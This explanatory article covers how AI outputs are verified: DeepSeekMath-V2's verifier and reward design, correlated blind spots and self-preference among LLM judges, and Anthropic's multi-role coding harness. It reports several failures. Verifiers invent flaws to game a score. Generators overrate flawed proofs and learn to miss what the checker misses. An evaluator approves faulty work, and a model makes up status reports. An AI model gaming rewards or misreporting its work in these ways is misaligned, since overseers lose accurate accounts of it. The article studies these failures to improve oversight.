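### Training the verifier

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

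The verifier is a language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

For example, the verifier gets a reward of 0.5 if it gives half marks to a proof that deserves zero. A format check sets the reward to 0 if the list or the score is missing.

A verifier can earn this reward in full without finding a proof's real flaw. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because of a gap in step 4. A verifier that overlooks the gap but invents an error in step 2 can still answer 0.5 and get the full reward, though its criticism would be useless to anyone trying to repair the proof.

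To close the loophole, the experts also graded the verifier's written criticisms, and the researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It judges whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Because the terms multiply, a verifier that guesses the right score but gets 0 for its criticism now receives no reward. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Those quality figures came from the meta-verifier, so they partly measure how well the verifier learned to get high marks from it. The meta-verifier also checks for invented faults, but a fault that the verifier omits affects the reward only through the score.

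### Rewarding an honest verdict

The trained verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof generator. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, the generator at first tended to label the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

Shao and colleagues therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof Y and an analysis Z that ends in its own score s′. The verifier gives the proof a score s, and a meta-verification check grades the analysis. If the format is right, the total is

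R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta(Z)

The table works this out for several cases, assuming the analysis gets full marks from the meta-verification check.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

By design, a generator that can't solve a problem earns more reward for admitting it than for bluffing, and still more for fixing the faults before finishing. This goes well beyond Chain-of-Agents, whose outcome reward did not score the verification passages.

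But the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which matches honesty only when the verifier is right. Suppose the verifier misses a fatal error and gives the proof a 1. A generator that notices the error and scores itself 0 earns 0.76, while one that overlooks it earns 1.00. Training therefore pushes the generator to miss the errors that the verifier regularly misses. This follows from the formula, but the paper doesn't measure how often it happens.

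### Shared starting points

In each round of training, the researchers first improved the verifier, then trained a separate copy of it, the generator, to write proofs. From the second round on, they started the new verifier from a checkpoint that combined the proof-checking and proof-writing skills from the previous round.

As the generator improved, it wrote proofs with subtler errors, and the verifier needed new graded examples to keep up. Grading by hand became slow, so Shao and colleagues automated it:

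1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, several meta-verification runs vote on whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive that vote, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

In the last two rounds, this process replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure. The fourth step has a weakness like that of the reward formula. If the verifier misses a certain kind of error however many times it runs, the process labels the faulty proof as correct and trains the next verifier on that label.

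### Contest results

For each of the hardest problems, DeepSeek had the model write 64 proofs and check each one 64 times. Code then picked the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses from its checks, and had the model write a revised proof for every pair. The process ended when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs.

| Contest | Problems | Fully solved | Score |
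|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 6 | 5 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6 | 4 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US and Canadian undergraduates) | 12 | 11 | 98.3% |

The olympiad scores are at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 beats that year's best human score of 90. One model did all the writing and checking, so learned self-verification can support very strong work.

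The paper gives less evidence on how accurate the model's self-judgement is. Shao and colleagues gave the model 32 separate tries at each of 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 olympiad and let it revise each proof up to seven times. The proofs it scored highest were much better than its average proof, but DeepSeek's own verifier judged that comparison. In the contests, every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model typically identified real faults in its work. Even if no wrong proof passed all 64 checks, 20 correct proofs are too few to rule out a long-run error rate as high as 14% among accepted proofs.

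The paper doesn't compare how often the model accepts wrong proofs it wrote with how often a separately trained verifier accepts them. That comparison would be the most useful one for an operator.

### Checks that remain outside the model

During training, experts graded the early proofs and criticisms, and a separate copy of the verifier scored the generator's output. An operator who runs the finished model has neither safeguard. The only remaining checks outside the weights are the search code, which counts the passes and decides when to stop, and whoever reads the final proof.

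During the search, an operator could send some of the 64 checks to another company's model, because each check is a separate call that contains the problem and the finished proof. This wouldn't work with an AFM model, which writes its verdict in the middle of its own reasoning. DeepSeek's generator was also trained to revise proofs in response to written criticism, which should help it use criticism from another model. The paper doesn't test such a replacement.

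Proof assistants such as Lean are a sound alternative for mathematics. They accept only proofs written in a formal language and check every step by code. According to Shao and colleagues, Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad. So an independent and much stricter check didn't require a worse result in that contest, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Most work that agents do, such as planning a trip or writing a report, has no equivalent of Lean.

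### When the checker shares the author's blind spots

In the earlier example, an agent gets 100 of 1,000 results wrong, and a checker that misses 20% of them lets 20 through. A checker that shares the agent's blind spots and misses 60% lets 60 through. If neither checker rejects any good results, 900 of the 920 accepted results (97.8%) are right with the first checker, and 900 of 960 (93.8%) with the second.

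Repeating the check widens the gap. Suppose the poorer checker can never detect 50 of the 100 errors and has a 20% chance of missing each of the other 50, independently on every try. The better checker has that same 20% chance of missing each of the 100. The table shows how many wrong results survive if one objection is enough to reject a result.

| Number of checks | Errors missed at random | Half the errors never visible |
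|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 4 | 52 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 50.4 |
| 64 | Practically 0 | 50 |

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives the general limit. If p₀ is the share of results that are right before checking and b the share of errors that the verifier never catches, endless checking can raise the share of right results only to

p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)b)

With p₀ at 0.9 and b at 0.5, that is 94.7%. Passing 64 checks by one model is therefore strong evidence against errors that the model sometimes detects, but it provides no evidence against those it always misses.

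The 60% in the example is close to a measured value. The same paper cites work by Tsui (2025), in which 14 open models failed on average to correct 64.5% of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when someone else appeared to have made them. If that result holds, part of the failure comes from the context in which a model reads its own work, not from a lack of knowledge. Presenting the proof as someone else's in a fresh call, as DeepSeek's search does, may remove that part without changing the model's weights.

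### Models judging their own work

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared checkers across 37 open models and nine sets of tasks. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example above, the gain is 7.8 points for the independent checker and 3.8 for the other.

Models gained least from checking themselves, somewhat more from a checker in the same family, and most from one in a different family. The more a solver's answers resembled the verifier's own, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Training for reasoning made two families of Qwen models better at solving problems and at checking other families, but more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

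Blind spots may be only part of the explanation. Qwen3 models already double-checked their work in 96% of their solutions, with phrases such as "let me check", so an extra round of self-checking had fewer easy errors left to find. Either explanation leads an operator to the same decision about whether to pay for that round. However, none of these models had gone through anything like DeepSeek's verifier training, and the largest gains were on mathematical and logical tasks, so proofs probably suit a learned verifier.

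Self-preference is a related problem, in which a judge rates its own output higher than the output deserves. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models for it with yes-or-no questions whose answers didn't depend on taste. Code could also answer them, such as whether a text contains commas or a program passes a certain test. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it passed its own failed outputs by the rate at which it passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

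On the programming tests, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 1.34 for Llama 4 Maverick and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time and hardly ever passed another model's failure, so even a few mistakes about its own code produce a large ratio. But those mistakes are the ones that matter when GPT-5 checks its own work. Four of the 12 judges, including Qwen3 235B with a ratio of 0.83, showed no statistically significant preference for their own programs. On the simpler instructions, only two judges showed a significant preference.

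Researchers disagree about how much of this is favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that can't solve a problem will misjudge any model's answer to it. They compared each judge's votes for its own answers with its votes for another model's answers, and only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) likewise found that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions the judge had got wrong.

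That defence doesn't help an operator much. A verifier is useful when the planner fails, but if both roles use one model, the verifier is also weakest in those cases. The customer receives the same error whether the verifier is biased towards its own model's output or can't recognise the mistake.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and removing the model names reduced this bias by only about 8%. The judges evidently respond to the content or style of the answer rather than the label. This is a reason for caution about DeepSeek's claim that, in tests without revision, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics tried, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs. The contest results are better evidence because human experts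 graded them.

### Different makers, similar errors

Taking the verifier from another company helps less than one might expect, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. If a planner picks a wrong option that the verifier would also have picked, the verifier is unlikely to flag the error. Some of the overlap may come from questions with one tempting wrong answer, but an agent's work also contains tempting mistakes.

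Using models from different companies reduced agreement on wrong answers only modestly. Among the 71 models, sharing a maker raised it by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. In the larger collection, a shared maker added almost 7 points and a shared architecture almost 8. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer in more than 99.8% of the cases where both failed, so an operator who paired them would not have had a real second opinion. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models.

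*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) repeated the exercise with models judging pairs of answers in which the better one was known. The correlation between two judges' errors was 0.42 for frontier models from different companies and 0.40 for two models from Google's Gemini family, so using judges from different companies did not reduce it. The correlation was 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight one.

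To see what such numbers would mean for an agent, take two verifiers that each miss a share m of wrong results, with correlation ρ between their misses. Both miss the same wrong result with probability

m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m at 20%, two independent verifiers would together let through 4 of 100 wrong results. They would let through about 5 at a correlation of 0.07 and about 11 at 0.42. At 0.42, the second verifier still catches almost half of what the first one missed, rather than the four-fifths the operator might have expected.

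Choosing a very different verifier can also lower accuracy. The open-weight judges were less accurate than the frontier ones on these pairs, and the mix of judges with the most independent evidence didn't always give the most accurate majority vote. Using a separate model as the judge isn't enough to prevent bias. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that all nine judges it tested gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own.

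*Beyond Self-Reflection* reports more encouraging results. Its agents saved written lessons from their runs, and two different models reviewed them. One reviewer rejected 60% of the wrong lessons and the other 68%. If their misses were independent, at least one of them would reject 87% of the wrong lessons, and the measured figure was 88%. The paper gives no item counts, and the percentages would fit as few as 25 wrong lessons, so the close match may be luck. Rejecting a lesson if either reviewer rejected it also discarded more good lessons, keeping 82% of them, compared with 88% or 90% for a single reviewer.

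The same study suggests that separating the roles can help even when one model fills all of them. When one model ran the tasks, drew the lessons and reviewed them in separate calls, the agent later completed 86.6% to 87.1% of its retail tasks, depending on the model. An agent that reflected on its own single run completed 82.9%, though it had fewer runs to learn from. With different models in the separate roles, the agent completed 88.6%.

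Panels of judges have a similarly mixed record. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it, and that the quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that when judges share blind spots, adding more of them can make the panel more likely to accept a wrong answer. It also reports that a fixed check misses stronger models' errors more often. Upgrading only the planner may therefore raise the verifier's miss rate, so an operator should measure that rate again on the new planner's mistakes.

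### Where self-checking sits in a network

If the checking inside a merged model occupied its own part of the network, an engineer might be able to repair that part without changing the rest. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, looked for such a part in a model with about 3 billion weights. They trained it on Countdown, a puzzle like Game of 24 but with a target that varies. After training, the model listed its attempts one by one, giving the number each reached and marking it "this works" or "not".

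The researchers suspected that the model checks an attempt by looking back at the target in the question. They searched its 576 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, and found 33 that paid particular attention to the target when an attempt succeeded. In 300 puzzles that the model had solved correctly, turning off just three of these heads made it reject its own correct answers almost every time. Turning off three random heads had far less effect. The model still proposed further attempts after rejecting its correct answers, so it had lost the ability to recognise success but not the ability to propose.

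Lee and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates solved from unsolved attempts. By shifting the activity along that direction, they could make the model report a failed attempt as solved or a solved one as failed. In principle, an engineer could have ordinary code check the arithmetic and use the same direction to write the correct verdict into the network, though the paper doesn't try this.

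The function was harder to isolate in a larger, more general model, a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers had to switch off 351 of its 1,920 attention heads, and even then the model usually marked the correct answer as wrong, then wrote "Wait" and corrected itself. Some other part of the network could evidently repeat the check. Switching off 18% of the heads would probably also damage much besides checking, but the experiment measured only the verdicts.

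Finding the heads that a check depends on also falls far short of being able to replace them. Lee and colleagues say that they found necessary components, not the whole mechanism, and that turning off other sets of heads could also disable checking. Countdown is an unusually easy case because the question gives the target, so the model only has to compare two numbers. Checking a proof, or noticing that a hotel is in the wrong town, takes general knowledge, and Lee and colleagues can only speculate that models use a similar structure for such checks.

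## Anthropic's coding harness: a separate evaluator around a trained model

Some developers add a separate evaluator to a model that can already plan and check its own work. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes one example, a harness from Anthropic for building web applications. It calls Anthropic's own model, Claude, in three roles: planner, generator and evaluator.

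Rajasekaran wanted to correct two faults that appeared when Claude worked alone for hours. Claude tended to lose track of the task as its context (the text it can take into account at once) filled up. It also confidently praised its own work when a person could see it was mediocre.

### Planner, generator and evaluator

Building an application goes through five steps:

1. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Rajasekaran told it to leave out technical details, because a mistake there would carry over into everything built later.
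2. The work is divided into sprints, each covering one feature. Before a sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, and the evaluator raises objections until the two agree on a "sprint contract".
3. The generator writes the code and assesses it before handing it over.
4. The evaluator opens the running application with Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, and clicks through it as a user would. It also tests the server and the database.
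5. The evaluator grades the product's depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults to repair.

The evaluator is therefore both critic and verifier. The roles communicate through files, so an operator can read what passes between them.

The contracts are detailed. For a tool that makes simple video games, the contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. The evaluator found that the rectangle-fill tool placed tiles only at the start and end of a mouse drag, and that the server misread the word "reorder" in a request as a number and returned an error. The code had passed its unit tests, which check small pieces of a program in isolation, despite the server fault, Prabaker says in Prabaker and Wilson (2026), *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*,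 a talk by two of Rajasekaran's colleagues.

### One product built twice

Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request for a game maker to the full harness and to a single agent, both running on Claude Opus 4.5.

| | Single agent | Three roles |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Editors | Usable, but with a cramped layout and a confusing order of steps | Richer and better laid out, but with the same confusing order of steps |
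| Playing the game | Characters appeared but didn't respond to the controls | Playable, with faulty physics and a wall the player couldn't get past |

The single agent built what looked like a game maker, but it couldn't produce a working game. The harness fixed this fault, which was the most important one, but cost 22 times as much.

These results come from a few uncontrolled runs by the model's own developer, and the person who built the harness judged the products. For $200, the single agent could have made about 22 attempts, and one of them might have been playable. The harness also added a planner and an evaluator at the same time, and the planner's 16-feature specification was far more ambitious than what the single agent attempted. The comparison therefore can't show how much the evaluator contributed, although the evaluator's logs record real bugs it found.

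### Making an evaluator sceptical

Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a standalone evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. Separating the two was not enough, because the evaluator was also a language model and tended to judge language models' output generously. In early runs it found genuine faults, then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work. It also tested the obvious features and missed bugs in less common uses.

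To correct this, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt. After several rounds he considered its grading reasonable, though it still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. An operator can do the same without access to the model's weights. The post doesn't report how often the evaluator wrongly approved work before and after the changes, so the claim of improvement is based on his judgement.

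Prabaker's analogy is that people can recognise what is wrong with a meal without being able to cook a better one. This explains why criticising work can be easier than producing it, but it would apply equally to a generator criticising itself. A more specific explanation is that the evaluator, like the critic in *DeepPresenter*, doesn't see the full record of the work. Prabaker's team tried showing it the generator's record but preferred a structured handover.

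### Removing parts as models improve

Rajasekaran argues that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that a newer model may make the assumption false. He first tried to simplify the harness by removing many parts at once, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which of them had mattered. He then removed one part at a time and checked how each removal affected the finished product. During this work, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could work coherently for longer.

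| Part | With Opus 4.5 | With Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Used | Kept, because the generator built fewer features without it |
| Sprints | One feature at a time | Removed |
| Evaluator | After every sprint | After the whole build, with repairs and further checks |

An earlier harness also cleared the model's context between sessions, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish when it estimated that its context was nearly full. Rajasekaran dropped these resets with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) also calls them "dead weight" from that model on. But in the talk, Prabaker dates the change to Opus 4.6, which suggests that some of this evidence is informal. The problem can also return in later models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that in very long sessions Fable 5 occasionally suggests starting a new one, most often when the harness displays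 a countdown of the remaining context.

Rajasekaran tested the simplified harness by asking it to build a music production program that runs in a browser. The job took 3 hours 50 minutes and cost $124.70. The evaluator found in its first check that users couldn't move audio clips along the timeline, and in its second that the record button didn't capture sound. The three checks cost only $10.39, but the two rounds of building prompted by the first two cost another $42.77. Together, the checks and those rounds made up 43% of the total cost.

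Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task lies beyond what the model does reliably alone. The cost of a missed fault matters too. Let q be the chance that the generator leaves a serious fault, d the chance that the evaluator catches it, S the saving from catching it early (after paying for the repair) and C the cost of the check. Ignoring false alarms, the check pays for itself if

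q × d × S > C

Each check of the music program cost about $3.50. If an evaluator catches half of all serious faults and each catch saves $100, checking saves money when the chance of a serious fault is above 7%. A new model that lowers that chance from 20% to 5% would make the evaluator cost more than it saves. But if each catch saves $10,000, the threshold falls to 0.07%, and the evaluator would still save money with the new model.

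### Anthropic's later advice

By July 2026, Anthropic had moved more of the checking out of the harness. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company deleted over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measured loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic turned the instructions for code review and verification into skills, which are files the model can load when it needs them. An operator can still rewrite these files, but the model now decides when to use them, much as an AFM model decides when to check its work.

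Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* states that Opus 5 verifies its work without being told to. It advises operators to remove instructions to verify with a subagent (a separate model call for part of a task), along with older verification steps in the harness. According to the guide, removing them saves tokens without lowering quality. An operator who keeps a separate verifier may therefore pay for both its check and the model's own.

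The guide to Fable 5 recommends nearly the opposite for long tasks. It advises operators to have subagents check the work against the specification at regular intervals, because verifiers with a fresh context "tend to outperform self-critique". The advice may differ because the models or the task lengths differ, but neither guide publishes the measurements behind it. Even the Opus 5 guide says the model works well in teams where one agent writes and another verifies. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends retesting any technique measured on one model before using it with another.

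A prompt can also make a model more honest about its own work. In Anthropic's tests, telling Fable 5 to check each progress claim against a tool result nearly eliminated made-up status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. So the difficulty Rajasekaran had making a generator self-critical may not apply to every model or kind of claim. Checking whether a test ran is much easier than judging whether a design is good.

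Other parts of a harness limit what the model may do, and even a more capable model still needs them. *Agent Harness Design* recommends giving actions that are hard to reverse their own tools, so that ordinary code can stop them and ask the user for confirmation. An editing tool can also refuse to overwrite a file that has changed since the model last read it. But Anthropic advises operators to keep re-evaluating these limits too. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second Claude judges whether a command is safe, which can reduce the need for dedicated tools. This replaces a fixed rule with a learned verifier, and Anthropic recommends it only for tasks where users trust the general direction of the work.

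### Separate review and self-review compared

Controlled experiments support a narrower claim than Rajasekaran's experience suggests. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) compared several kinds of review on 105 programming problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role.

| Method | Agents | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% |
| The agent reviews its own code | 1 | 77% |
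| One separate reviewer | 2 | 77% |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% |
| Three reviewers and one that combines their reviews | 5 | 82% |
| A reviewer and a critic of the review | 3 | 87% |

Adding one separate reviewer made no difference to the overall score. The best method used a critic to challenge the review before the programming agent acted on it, and solved about ten more problems than self-review. Qiu and Gill attribute this gain to the exchange between reviewer and critic. But their method also let the agent edit its code repeatedly, while an agent with a single reviewer could edit only once, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

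The same pair did worse than a single reviewer at finding the problems that human reviewers had raised in 100 real code changes. In one case the critic pointed out a genuine bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill then rewrote the prompts so that the reviewer had to cite code to settle such objections. The pair's score rose from 0.457 to 0.533 on a scale from 0 to 1, the highest of the methods tested. They measured this on the same 100 changes that had exposed the weakness, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

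*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a fresh context helps a reviewer. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The F1 score in the table combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its objections that matched a planted error.

| Review | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, sees only the finished work | 28.6% |
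| Same session, first review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, also sees the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

Review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single self-review was not statistically significant. The lead would have been significant if Song had not excluded one self-review run whose records could not be verified. Every method found less than 30% of the planted errors.

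Song's reviewers read the work, whereas Rajasekaran's evaluator operated the application in a browser. Much of that evaluator's value may have come from browser access, which would also help a generator that tested its own work properly. None of these experiments compares a generator with a separate evaluator when both have equal access to the running application.

*Trace2Eval* (2026) found that coding agents improved their work more when they revised it with an evaluator's feedback than without guidance, although some tasks came out worse. Its case studies suggest that feedback helps most when it identifies a concrete defect and a repair that someone can verify. The sprint contracts encouraged this kind of feedback.

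### What an operator can swap

The evaluator in Anthropic's harness is swappable in one sense. An operator can change its prompt, grading criteria and tools, or send its calls to a different model. The operator can also choose a model for each role. Wilson's example is planning with Opus 4.6 and coding with the cheaper Sonnet 4.6.

In another sense nothing is swappable, because every role runs on a model whose weights the operator can't edit. The roles differ only in their input, tools and prompts. When one model fills every role, the evaluator may miss the same errors as the generator, as may happen when DeepSeekMath-V2 checks its own proofs. Claude also couldn't hear the music program's output, whatever its prompt. The evaluator could operate the controls, but human listeners had to discover that the music was poor.

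Even a prompt change can affect more than one role. In an earlier experiment with web page design, Rajasekaran gave the generator and the evaluator the same grading criteria. A phrase about "museum quality" made the designs look more alike, and the first drafts were better than those of an unprompted model before the evaluator had given any feedback. An operator could edit only the evaluator's copy, but the generator would then work towards a different standard from the one used to grade its designs.

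Replacing the model behind the evaluator can change how strict it is. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model may take an instruction such as "be conservative" literally and report fewer bugs. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three agents graded 117 research papers that they had written. OpenAI's Codex gave the lowest scores and Kimi Code the highest, regardless of which agent had written the papers. These differences were larger than any preference the agents had for their own work. An operator who swaps the evaluator's model may therefore have to reset the pass marks.

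The harness must also confirm that the new evaluator completed its review. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes software that sends a coding agent's finished work to another company's model. Its pilot covered only 20 pairs of tasks and measured what the reviewers found, not whether the code improved. But tests of the software itself showed that it could record a cancelled review as completed, which could have led an operator to release unreviewed code.
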